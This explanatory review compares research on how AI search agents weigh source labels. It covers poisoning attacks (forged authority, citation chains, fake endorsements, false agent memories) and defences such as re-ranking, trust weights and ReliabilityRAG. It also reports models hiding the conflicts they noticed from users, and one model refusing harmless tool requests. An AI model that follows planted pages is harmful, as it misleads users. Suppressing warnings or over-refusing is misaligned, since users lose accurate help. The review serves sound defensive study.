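Real search differs from choosing between two identical texts because each site has its own offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (October 2026) let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Each of the 4,822 requests had specific requirements, such as a price limit, and the models chose from up to ten results at a time.

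To compare sites fairly, the researchers had another model check which requirements each result met, without showing it the result's source. They then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They also repeated each search with the list rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position.

A site might still look good only because it had weak competitors. The researchers therefore gave each site a rating β, much like a chess rating, which takes account of the sites it competed against. An average site has a rating of 0. They converted the rating into a preference score:

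preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2)).

Here ν reflects how often the model selects both results or neither, which counts as a tie. If ν is 4, a site with a rating of 0.6 scores 0.10, which means the model selects its results 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and these preferences were mostly similar across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which sells a similar range of goods. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

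The researchers next looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. They counted only comparisons in which the model chose exactly one of the two. The table shows how often it chose the one that met fewer requirements.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
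| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Suppose a traveller wants a hotel with parking and a pool. If a favoured site offers a hotel with only a pool and an avoided site offers one with both, the model picks the worse hotel in about two out of three decided cases. If the sites are swapped, it almost never does.

The site's name may not explain all of this. A favoured site might write clearer descriptions or offer something useful that the traveller didn't ask for. The researchers also identified the preferred sites from the same searches, so an attractive listing could both raise its site's rating and be chosen over a better result.

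They therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they hid web addresses and site names, which lowered the scores of preferred sites by about 6 points and raised those of avoided sites by about 6. The median scores for the most common sites had been +15 and −18, so much of the preference probably came from differences in the listings. For most models, revealing the web address alone restored nearly all of the lost effect.

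In the second test, each model chose between two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers then swapped the site labels without changing the descriptions. Models chose products with the preferred label more often than those with the avoided label, by 19 points (GPT-5.4-nano) to 65 points (Llama-4-Maverick). The difference was 9–21 points for academic papers and 3–24 points for hotels, though the hotel result could be due to chance for three models. The label affects selection, but the 68% figure measures the combined effect of the label and everything else that distinguishes the sites.

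### How a preference forms

The sites that met users' requirements more often also tended to have higher preference scores. A model might learn this pattern in training and then apply it to individual results. Song and colleagues tested this by training three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between equally good products. When each shop had the better product in half the training pairs, the models showed no preference.

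The same method also reduced an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over its competitors in 54–63% of equal pairs. Training on balanced examples reduced this to 50–52%. A developer could use such training without deciding which shop the model should favour, as long as the examples record which product is better.

Missing information makes the preference stronger. When a request set a price limit but the listing gave no price, models sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop usually had low prices. In one test, five models chose the favoured shop's product in 69–96% of such pairs of listings. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced this share by 3–28 percentage points.

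Telling the model that a shop's web address had nothing to do with the price changed the rate by at most 1.3 points, while telling it that the *other* shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7–23 points. But the second instruction only replaces one assumption with another, and the operator needs to know in advance which shop the model undervalues.

### Reputation or bias?

Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Institutions can serve private interests, and a person may know more than a newspaper about events in their own town. Whether a preference is reasonable depends on what the source's name adds to the rest of the evidence.

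When a model compares two products and can't see the price of one, the shop's name is some evidence about that price if the shop really is cheaper on average. Once both prices are visible, the average no longer matters. The name may still be evidence about delivery or refunds, so a small preference between otherwise equal products can be sensible. Choosing a product that fails a stated requirement is harder to defend, because the user has already said what matters.

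A reasonable preference also depends on the subject. In one test by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The difference seems to reflect knowledge of what the journal publishes.

Liao and Cao compared a model's preferences with experts' ratings of eight news outlets and found a rank correlation of 0.88. The model's main mistake was to overrate the *Daily Mail*, which it placed above the *Daily Mirror*, contrary to the experts. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The experts rated how factual each outlet was overall, so the agreement doesn't show that the model should believe a particular article.

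A preference is easier to call biased when it follows a detail that says little about accuracy:

- **Nationality.** Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements. The models largely agreed when they didn't know who had written a statement. Agreement broke down when the researchers named a human author's nationality or said that another model was the author.
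- **Human authorship.** Three older models tested by Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. An attacker can add that label for nothing.
- **The presence of a citation.** Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real or invented references to true and false claims. Averaged over all claims, any reference increased errors in all seven models, but the prestige of the journal hardly mattered.

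The last result needs careful interpretation. The largest increases, of up to 22 points, came when the researchers attached invented references to true claims. Many of these references came from an unrelated field, so a model could reasonably have treated them as a warning sign. With false claims, an invented reference made three of the models more accurate.

Even a source with real expertise can make answers worse if a model defers to it too readily. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out when changing an answer pays off on yes-or-no questions. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of wrong answers the model changes, and h the share of right answers it changes, then

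change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If disagreement makes it abandon 10% of its right answers, it loses nine, so it must correct nine of its ten wrong answers to break even. In general, accuracy rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects and h is the share of right answers it abandons. In this example, a/(1 − a) is 9.

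Tang and Lin gave models 1,989 questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. After a model answered, they told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed, but gave no reason. All five models in the main test became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

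Most of that loss can come from the disagreement itself, so the researchers also attributed the same argument to an anonymous assistant and to an expert. With the expert label, three models went against their first answer 4.4–5.6 percentage points more often. For four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-terra, the average increase was only 2 points. The "expert" in these tests always took the opposite side, regardless of the evidence. A real expert would be right more often, so deferring to one would cause a smaller loss.

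How much a model should defer to a source can also depend on the page's date. Suppose the housing ministry and a tenants' charity publish different notice periods, and one of them is right. If the ministry's pages are right 95% of the time and the charity's 85%, the odds favour the ministry by (0.95 × 0.15) to (0.05 × 0.85), or about 3.4:1. But if the ministry's page is from before the law changed, perhaps only 20% of such pages are still right. The odds then favour the charity by about 23:1, and a model that always puts government first will usually give the tenant the wrong notice period.

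## Do source labels protect a model from poisoned pages?

If a firm plants a false notice period on an unknown blog, a model that trusts the housing ministry more than the blog has some protection. But the firm can move the same text to a new website named after an invented tenancy institute, so the protection depends on who chooses the label. In some experiments, researchers gave poisoned pages labels that made them look doubtful, while in others they labelled the pages as an attacker would.

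### The same pages with and without addresses

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, by Tianyi Hu and colleagues, comes close to testing the label alone. The researchers collected 144 questions with fast-changing answers and gave three models a fixed set of documents for each. Every set contained genuine pages with the right answer. The researchers then added up to 20 misleading documents of four kinds:

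- **Outdated pages** are real pages from before the answer changed.
- **Near misses** are real pages that answer a slightly different question, for example about the United States instead of the world.
- **Republished pages** are outdated pages with a new date.
- **Fabricated pages** are copies of genuine pages in which a language model has changed the answer and left most of the text alone.

The republished and fabricated pages had addresses on invented domains such as totally-real-news.info and trust-me-sources.info. In a final condition, the models read the same documents in the same order but without addresses. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

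| Documents added to the genuine pages | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All four kinds, addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| All four kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Showing the addresses raised accuracy by a modest 6 to 9 percentage points, though the addresses were blatant warnings. With them visible, the models still did 12.5 to 18.7 points worse than when all the misleading pages were real. The task was possible, since two people who checked 30 of the questions could always identify the right answer.

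The gain also can't be credited to the suspicious domains alone, because the researchers hid the addresses of the genuine pages too. That removed signs that the genuine pages were trustworthy as well as signs that the poisoned ones were not. A real attacker would pick a less suspicious domain, so the model would have only the genuine pages' addresses to help it.

In another test, Hu and colleagues swapped the domains of the genuine and poisoned pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 23.6 points, more than twice the loss from hiding the addresses, because the models were clearly using the domains and the false ones misled them. Swapping the dates of genuine and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

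The models made better use of the addresses when they had to judge the documents first. In one version, each model rated every document for relevance and reliability, discarded the bad ones and answered from the rest. With addresses shown, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. Without addresses, it helped less, and both models reached 43.1%. The paper gives contradictory figures for GLM-4.7-Flash. Yao and colleagues' authority filter also worked by making source quality a separate decision.

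### Labels from the search tool

A search provider could attach its own rating to a domain so that the model doesn't have to judge it. Yang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a larger study of how models respond when their tools return false information. They let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions and rewrote the results to support a wrong answer. For example, the results might name the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current leader.

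The models adopted the wrong answer 68.0% of the time on average. The rate was 56.4% on questions they had answered correctly without searching. In a test with fewer questions, four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

The researchers then labelled the false results for six of the models and told those models to consider the labels. Some labels named a source, and others rated reliability in words or as a number up to 1.

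| Label on the false results | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |

The best label, "Low", reduced adoption by 5.1 points. Much of that came from GPT-OSS-20B, where adoption fell by 14.2 points, compared with 2.2 to 4.8 points for the other five models.

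Every label reduced adoption of the false results, even "High" and Wikipedia, which should have made them more convincing. Part of the reduction probably came from the instruction to consider the labels, which models in the unlabelled condition didn't receive. Comparing labels with each other avoids this problem. "Low" reduced adoption by 4.6 points more than "High", and X by only 1.3 points more than Wikipedia.

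These effects are surprisingly small, given how strongly models prefer some sources in other tests. The likely reason is that the researchers rewrote all the search results, so the models had no accurate result to prefer, and a "Low" label on a result doesn't supply the right answer. Models in Ahdritz and Kleiman's media literacy test also often repeated a poor source when it was the only one with an answer.

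The models also often ignored their own warnings. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false search result, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

### When the attacker chooses the label

An attacker wouldn't label a planted page "Low", and in SearchGEO, a test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, the planted pages look as trustworthy as the attacker can make them. The test has 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every request once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, which makes 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's invented product or service, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional".

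Overall success ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended heavily on what the attacker forged.

| Attack | Planted pages | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Promotion in the search snippet but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
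| One source with forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Apparently independent sources that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Attacks that forged signs of trustworthiness worked far better than those that hid something in the page. But the table doesn't show that agreement is more persuasive than authority, because the agreement attack used three pages and the authority attack used only one.

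The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject: 65.7% for consumer technology, 42.0% for legal questions (including some about tenants' rights), 23.1% for health and 18.2% for finance. In 15% of failed citation chains, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product.

Chen and colleagues tried to protect three models by prompting them to rank evidence by quality, check that domains were authentic and look for two or three independent sources. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

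For Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt stopped every attack with hidden evidence. But the success rate of the forged authority only fell from 27.3% to 25.0%, and that of the citation chain rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. The chain's success makes sense because it contains what the prompt tells the model to look for: an authority and two other sources that support it.

The software around the model can also change how often a forged label works. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the forged-authority attack succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 27.3% without OpenClaw. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw halved the same attack's success rate. The researchers didn't determine which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

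### Institutions and formats in research reports

Deep research systems run many searches, take notes and write a long report, which might help them catch more planted pages than a model that answers quickly. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research.

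For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers invented a false conclusion and had a language model write documents that supported it. In one task, the documents praised a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program. They varied the publisher from prestigious ("MIT Quantum Simulation Center") to obscure ("Gaussian Software Enthusiasts Forum"), and the format from scientific paper to social media post. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

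| Planted documents | Open-source systems (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers, medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers, low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog articles, high-authority publisher | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high-authority publisher | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts, high-authority publisher | 37.5% | 28% |

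The first three rows isolate the effect of the label fairly well, because the researchers told the language model to change only the apparent publisher and address, and to write equally well for all of them. A less prestigious publisher made the false conclusion less persuasive, by 14.8 points in the open-source systems and 46 points in Gemini Deep Research.

The format is a weaker test because a paper describes methods and gives detailed results, while a post states the same claim in a few lines. The systems may have responded to the amount of apparent evidence as well as to the look of the document.

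It is tempting to read Gemini's 8% as a success. The system did distrust obscure publishers, but an attacker who can type any name would choose a prestigious one and succeed 54% of the time. When the attacker picks the label, the highest figure in the table is the one that matters. The more a system relies on a label that anyone can forge, the more the attacker gains by forging it. (Gemini's figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers had to supply the documents through its interface for users' own files. Gemini may have assumed that the user trusted them.)

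In the open-source systems, the timing of the planted documents mattered more than their publisher. When they appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. When they appeared just before the system wrote the report, 85.5% did, presumably because the system had no time left to find anything that contradicted them.

Before the experiment, five models with search access checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as misleading. Three of the five were the models used in the open-source systems. They recognised the documents as misleading when that was their only task, but often failed to do so while writing a report.

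Verification helped somewhat. Without a defence, DeerFlow adopted 60–76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. A prompt to confirm important claims reduced this to 37–57%, and a separate check of the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both worked best for two of the three models, but with Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow still adopted 62%, slightly more than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it may have found the planted documents again and counted them as confirmation.

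### An endorsement and a recent date

An attacker can also forge several cues at once. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that needs only one planted document. The document includes a claim that a suitable institution has recently confirmed the false answer.

To measure the effect of this claim, the researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. They changed the answers in genuine documents and mixed the altered documents with correct ones. The table shows how often GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the false answer on average.

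| Share of correct documents | Altered documents | Altered documents with endorsement and recent date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.2% | 60.9% |
| 67% | 12.8% | 45.3% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 45.3% |

Without the endorsement, models mostly gave the correct answer once most of the documents were correct. Adding the endorsement led them to give the false answer almost half the time, even when three out of four documents were correct and the model already knew the answer. GPT-4o changed most, with its rate of false answers rising from 2.5% to 46.1%.

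The researchers never tested the institution and the date separately, so the experiment can't show which one caused the effect. The added text also repeated the false answer in words chosen to match the question, which alone could have made that answer more persuasive. A fairer comparison would have added an equally long passage without the institution and the date. The models are old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

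Still, the attacker writes both cues in the same passage, so a model shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

### The cost of suspicion

A model could avoid all these attacks by rejecting anything unfamiliar, but then it would also reject honest pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model that resisted every attack in the main SearchGEO test, sometimes rejected honest pages.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues sent models ten requests for "skills", add-ons that let OpenClaw perform tasks such as booking travel or running payroll. All ten were for tasks where a mistake could have serious consequences. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, and it didn't give a useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time.

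The researchers then planted three sources that recommended an invented skill. Claude rejected the skill in all ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and supplied the command to install it.

The two models had looked almost equally safe in the main test, where attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded only 0.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4-mini did well because it relied on what it already knew. It searched only 1.4 times per case, compared with 2.3 for Claude. Prior knowledge helps little with unfamiliar subjects, such as the restaurants in Luo and Chen's test.

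Claude's suspicion was also fairly specific. It didn't reject a rival assistant, Hermes Agent, in any of three clean cases, or ordinary developer tools in any of eight. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw requests to harmless tasks, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting the product but gave a useful answer in only one of the four. The samples are small, but the results suggest that Claude was reacting partly to the stakes and partly to the name OpenClaw.

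How much suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common poisoned results are. Suppose a defence prevents a share g of wrong answers when the search results are false, but costs a share c of right answers when they are honest. If p is the proportion of searches with false results, the defence pays off when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + g).

Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to compare search results with their own knowledge. It reduced how often models adopted false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, so the gain in accuracy, g, is at most 7.8 points, because not every model that resists a false answer finds the right one. When the search results were correct, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, a loss, c, of 3.3 points. The prompt does more harm than good unless at least 3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8), or about 30%, of searches return false results.

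A different prompt told models to check conflicting results by searching again. It reduced adoption slightly less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy with honest results at 94.2%. This makes it the better choice at any realistic level of poisoning, although it requires extra searches.

### When repetition and rank matter

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a single source swayed models that had to answer at once. In SearchGEO, repetition did not sway Gemini 3 Flash, which could keep searching, but adding different sources did. The agreement attack succeeded against it 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra documents made less difference in the open-source systems that Zhu and colleagues tested. One planted document led 54.7% of reports to adopt the false conclusion, and adding more never raised this above 61.0%.

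The agreeing sources in the SearchGEO test looked like an institution, a news site and a forum, while Zhu and colleagues' documents all had the same format and level of authority. Some of the false conclusions also concerned things that don't exist, which few genuine pages would mention. When nothing contradicts the first document, a second makes less difference. But this can't be the full explanation, because adoption by Gemini Deep Research doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

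Search rank mattered a lot in Luo and Chen's test but made almost no difference in Zhu and colleagues' test, where adoption was 66.2% at the top of the results and 64.5% at the bottom. In SearchGEO, the agreement attack succeeded 77% of the time at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With about 44 cases per position, the lower rate in the middle could be chance.

The ability to keep searching may also explain this conflict, but so may the number of planted pages. Luo and Chen's rank test used one, while the other two studies used up to three. A single false page competes with more real pages. None of the three studies varied both factors in one experiment.

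Rank still matters to an attacker on the real web, where nobody guarantees a planted page a place in the results, as SearchGEO did.

### Labels that the attacker can't choose

The labels that helped in these experiments were an absurd domain, a low reliability rating and an obscure publisher, and they helped because the researchers had attached these unflattering labels to false pages. An absurd domain or an obscure publisher protects a model only from a careless attacker, because a careful one would choose a plausible domain and invent a better publisher name.

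A reliability rating is more promising because the search provider assigns it, so the attacker can't simply type a new one. But Yang and colleagues rated pages they already knew were false. A real provider would have to work out which pages deserve a low rating, and if it relied on the publisher's name or the date on the page, the attacker could forge those instead.

That leaves labels on honest pages that an attacker can't copy, such as a ministry's real domain. SearchGEO assumes that attackers don't control .gov or .edu sites, but it didn't test whether models look for such a site when a forged institute's page contradicts it. The assumption matters because, in the domain swap by Hu and colleagues, models did much worse when the false pages had the genuine domains.

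An impressive name at the top of a page therefore gives the tenant no reason to believe the notice period stated there. The ministry's domain is a better reason, as long as the model compares the page with the ministry's own and the attacker hasn't published there.

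## Can source signals be built into retrieval, training and publishing?

A system can do more than rely on the model to spot the housing ministry's page. Search software can rank or drop pages by source before the model reads them, developers can train models to weigh sources, and publishers can sign what they publish. Ahmed and colleagues' date-based re-ranker and Yao and colleagues' authority filter both operated during retrieval. A simpler method gives each type of source a fixed rating.

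### Ranking pages by type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability prior, a number for how far to trust that type of source before reading the document:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s).

Here q is the question, d the document and λ(s) the prior for its source type s. The researchers chose the priors by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

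The table applies these priors to four invented results of the tenant's search.

| Page | Similarity | Source type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's current page | 0.70 | Government | 0.630 |
| Ministry's page from before the law changed | 0.75 | Government | 0.675 |
| False deadline on a blog | 0.92 | Blog | 0.460 |
| Same false text on the site of an invented institute | 0.92 | Organisation's report | 0.644 |

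Ranking by similarity alone would put the false deadline first. Adding a prior for source type moves the blog to the bottom, but the ministry's outdated page then comes first, because the prior is the same for old and new pages. The institute's copy also still ranks above the ministry's current page.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on ten medical questions and 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading claims. For each question, the software took the 15 most similar documents, re-ranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 48% to 72%. The priors contain no information about a document's topic, so the relevant documents in this collection probably came mostly from highly rated types of source.

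The protection against misleading documents was much weaker. They took 16 of the 50 places under similarity alone and 14 with the priors. For two questions, their number rose from one to two. This is a poor result given that every misleading document was accurately labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so the software did not have to identify the bad sources itself. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could claim a better source type, and documents with forged labels were harder to keep out.

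Wider gaps between the priors might keep out more bad documents. In a test with four of the questions, narrowing the gaps removed most of the gain in relevance. However, a very strong prior can exclude legitimate pages.

### What a strong penalty costs

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this cost in the memory of an AI agent, where the agent saves notes and retrieves them in later conversations. The system, Aegis, labels each memory by the channel through which it arrived. The user's own conversation counts as internal, while web pages and the output of tools count as untrusted. Apart from some smaller terms, the ranking score is

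score = w × similarity + v × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. An untrusted memory therefore outranks an internal one only if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × v/w. With the default weights (w = 0.60, v = 0.15), that margin is 0.175. With a stronger trust weight (w = 0.45, v = 0.35), it is 0.544.

Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a standard test of agent memory, and added three false memories for each. These were plain statements, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists, and made up 1.2% of the collection. A filter that screens new memories for suspicious content rejected none of the 360. Because the false memories reused the wording of the questions, their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. This gap exceeds the default margin but not the stronger one.

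The table shows the share of questions the agent answered correctly.

| Memories | No trust weight | Default weight | Stronger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | – | – |
| False memories added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories added, and many harmless memories also untrusted | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The default weight made no measurable difference. The stronger weight recovered part of the lost accuracy, but when the true evidence had come through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. In that case, the ranking excluded every memory containing the evidence for all 120 questions, and the agent nearly always said that it didn't know rather than giving a false answer.

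The 70.0% also overstates how well the defence works. All the harmless untrusted memories in that test were irrelevant to the questions, so excluding untrusted memories removed distractions as well as lies.

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of score has no usable trust weight, since any weight that stops the attacker also excludes honest untrusted content. The experiment tested only two weights, and one with a margin just above 0.32 might have excluded less of that content. But the attack was deliberately crude, and an attacker who tried several wordings could probably gain more than 0.32.

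The last row of the table is close to the normal case for a model that reads the web. Every page comes through the same untrusted channel, so Aegis's label can't distinguish the ministry's page from the planted blog. Ratings for individual domains could, but a strong penalty on low-rated domains would also hide an honest small site when it is the only one with the answer.

Karunanidhi instead suggests a quota on how much of the model's input can come from untrusted sources, without lowering their scores. Nobody has tested it on this system. A quota of three places out of 15 would keep some room for honest memories from untrusted sources, but three planted memories could fill it if they matched the question better than the honest ones.

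Any such scheme also needs labels that stay attached to text when it is processed. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes how an agent can summarise an untrusted web page and later treat the summary as its own note, so the software has to record where the text came from when saving it.

### Search rank and agreement between pages

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use a cue that the page's author can't simply type, the page's position in the search results. Their argument is that search engines have spent over twenty years fighting manipulation, so an attacker will find it harder to corrupt the top result than the tenth. The method combines rank with agreement:

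1. The model answers the question from each page separately. The software drops pages that don't contain an answer.
2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest group of pages with no contradictions inside it. If several groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The model answers again, using only that group.

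The pages can be treated as points in a graph, with a line between any two that contradict each other. The chosen group is then a maximum independent set, the largest set of points with no lines between them. For up to about 20 pages, a computer can try every possible group in milliseconds.

Suppose the tenant's search returns five pages:

| Rank | Page | Notice period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solicitor's article from 2019 | 4 weeks |
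| 2 | Ministry's current page | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Forum post from 2020 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | Planted page | 2 weeks |
| 5 | Tenants' charity, current | 8 weeks |

The software discards the planted page because it contradicts all the others. The remaining four pages form two groups of two, and the software picks the group with the solicitor's article because that article ranks first. The method stops the attack but gives the tenant the old notice period.

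Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where attackers control at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes. Once there are enough pages, the chance that the chosen group contains a corrupted page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The result does not depend on rank, which the method uses only to break ties.

The checker must meet a strict condition. If m pages are honest, its probability of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two of them must be below μ/m, where μ is a constant smaller than one half. With ten pages, eight of them honest, the error rate must be below 6.25%. With 20 pages, 16 of them honest, it must be below about 3.1%. So more pages improve the guarantee only if the checker is accurate enough to meet the lower limit. The researchers' checker gets about 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong and 30% of deliberately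 hard ones. Those tests have three possible labels, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with these limits, but they give no evidence that the condition holds in practice.

The guarantee also depends on honest pages agreeing, where "honest" means any page the attacker hasn't touched. Outdated pages are honest in this sense, but they contradict current ones.

Dropping pages without an answer can also push the attacker's share above the limit of one fifth. If six of ten pages don't answer the question and one of the other four is planted, the attacker controls a quarter of the pages that count. If only the planted page has an answer, that answer is chosen because there is no other.

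In experiments, the method worked well against a single corrupted page. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on two sets of questions with ten pages each, when one page contained hidden instructions to give a false answer. The researchers report similar results for pages with false statements.

| Questions and method | No attack | First result corrupted | Tenth result corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
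| RealtimeQA, all pages | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Natural Questions, all pages | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

For longer lists, the researchers use rank more heavily. The software draws two pages at random and has the model answer from them. It repeats this 20 times, then looks for the largest consistent group of answers. Each page is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it. On a cleaned-up set of questions with 50 pages each, this version performed reasonably well when the attacker had corrupted the bottom 40% of the list, but with these weights those 20 pages together get less than 4% of the draws. When the attacker corrupted only the top result, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 77% to 69%.

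The defence is therefore only as good as the search engine's choice of top results. In Luo and Chen's sample, more than half of the first-place results were pages on which anyone can publish. Methods that rely on agreement alone also depend on the quality of the retrieved documents. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other retrieved documents, and can fail when most of them are unreliable.

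### Can a model learn which sources deserve trust?

Developers could also change the model itself. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models usually learn from text with no information about its origin, so they have to tell sources apart mostly by style. This might explain why they later use source labels so unevenly.

The idea that training can teach a model to weigh sources goes back to experiments from 2023. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

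In the first stage, the model read definitions of aliases, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition had one of two random strings in front, which served as a tag for its source. The model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. The answers were always consistent with the definitions that had one tag (xyz was a queen, for example) and never with those that had the other.

In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions about them. When later tested on these aliases, it did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage had rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have applied what it had learned about them earlier.

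A source's good reputation also led the model to absorb its false statements. In a variant of the experiment, only 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct. The model absorbed the wrong definitions with that tag more than the correct definitions with the other tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong ones. A model could absorb false statements from a poisoned or outdated page on a trusted site in the same way if the page got into its training data.

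The evidence has limits. In one test, definitions with a brand-new tag did even better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also saw the effect only when they trained the model on the definitions, not when they put the definitions in the prompt, which is where a web-grounded model gets its pages.

### Training with web addresses

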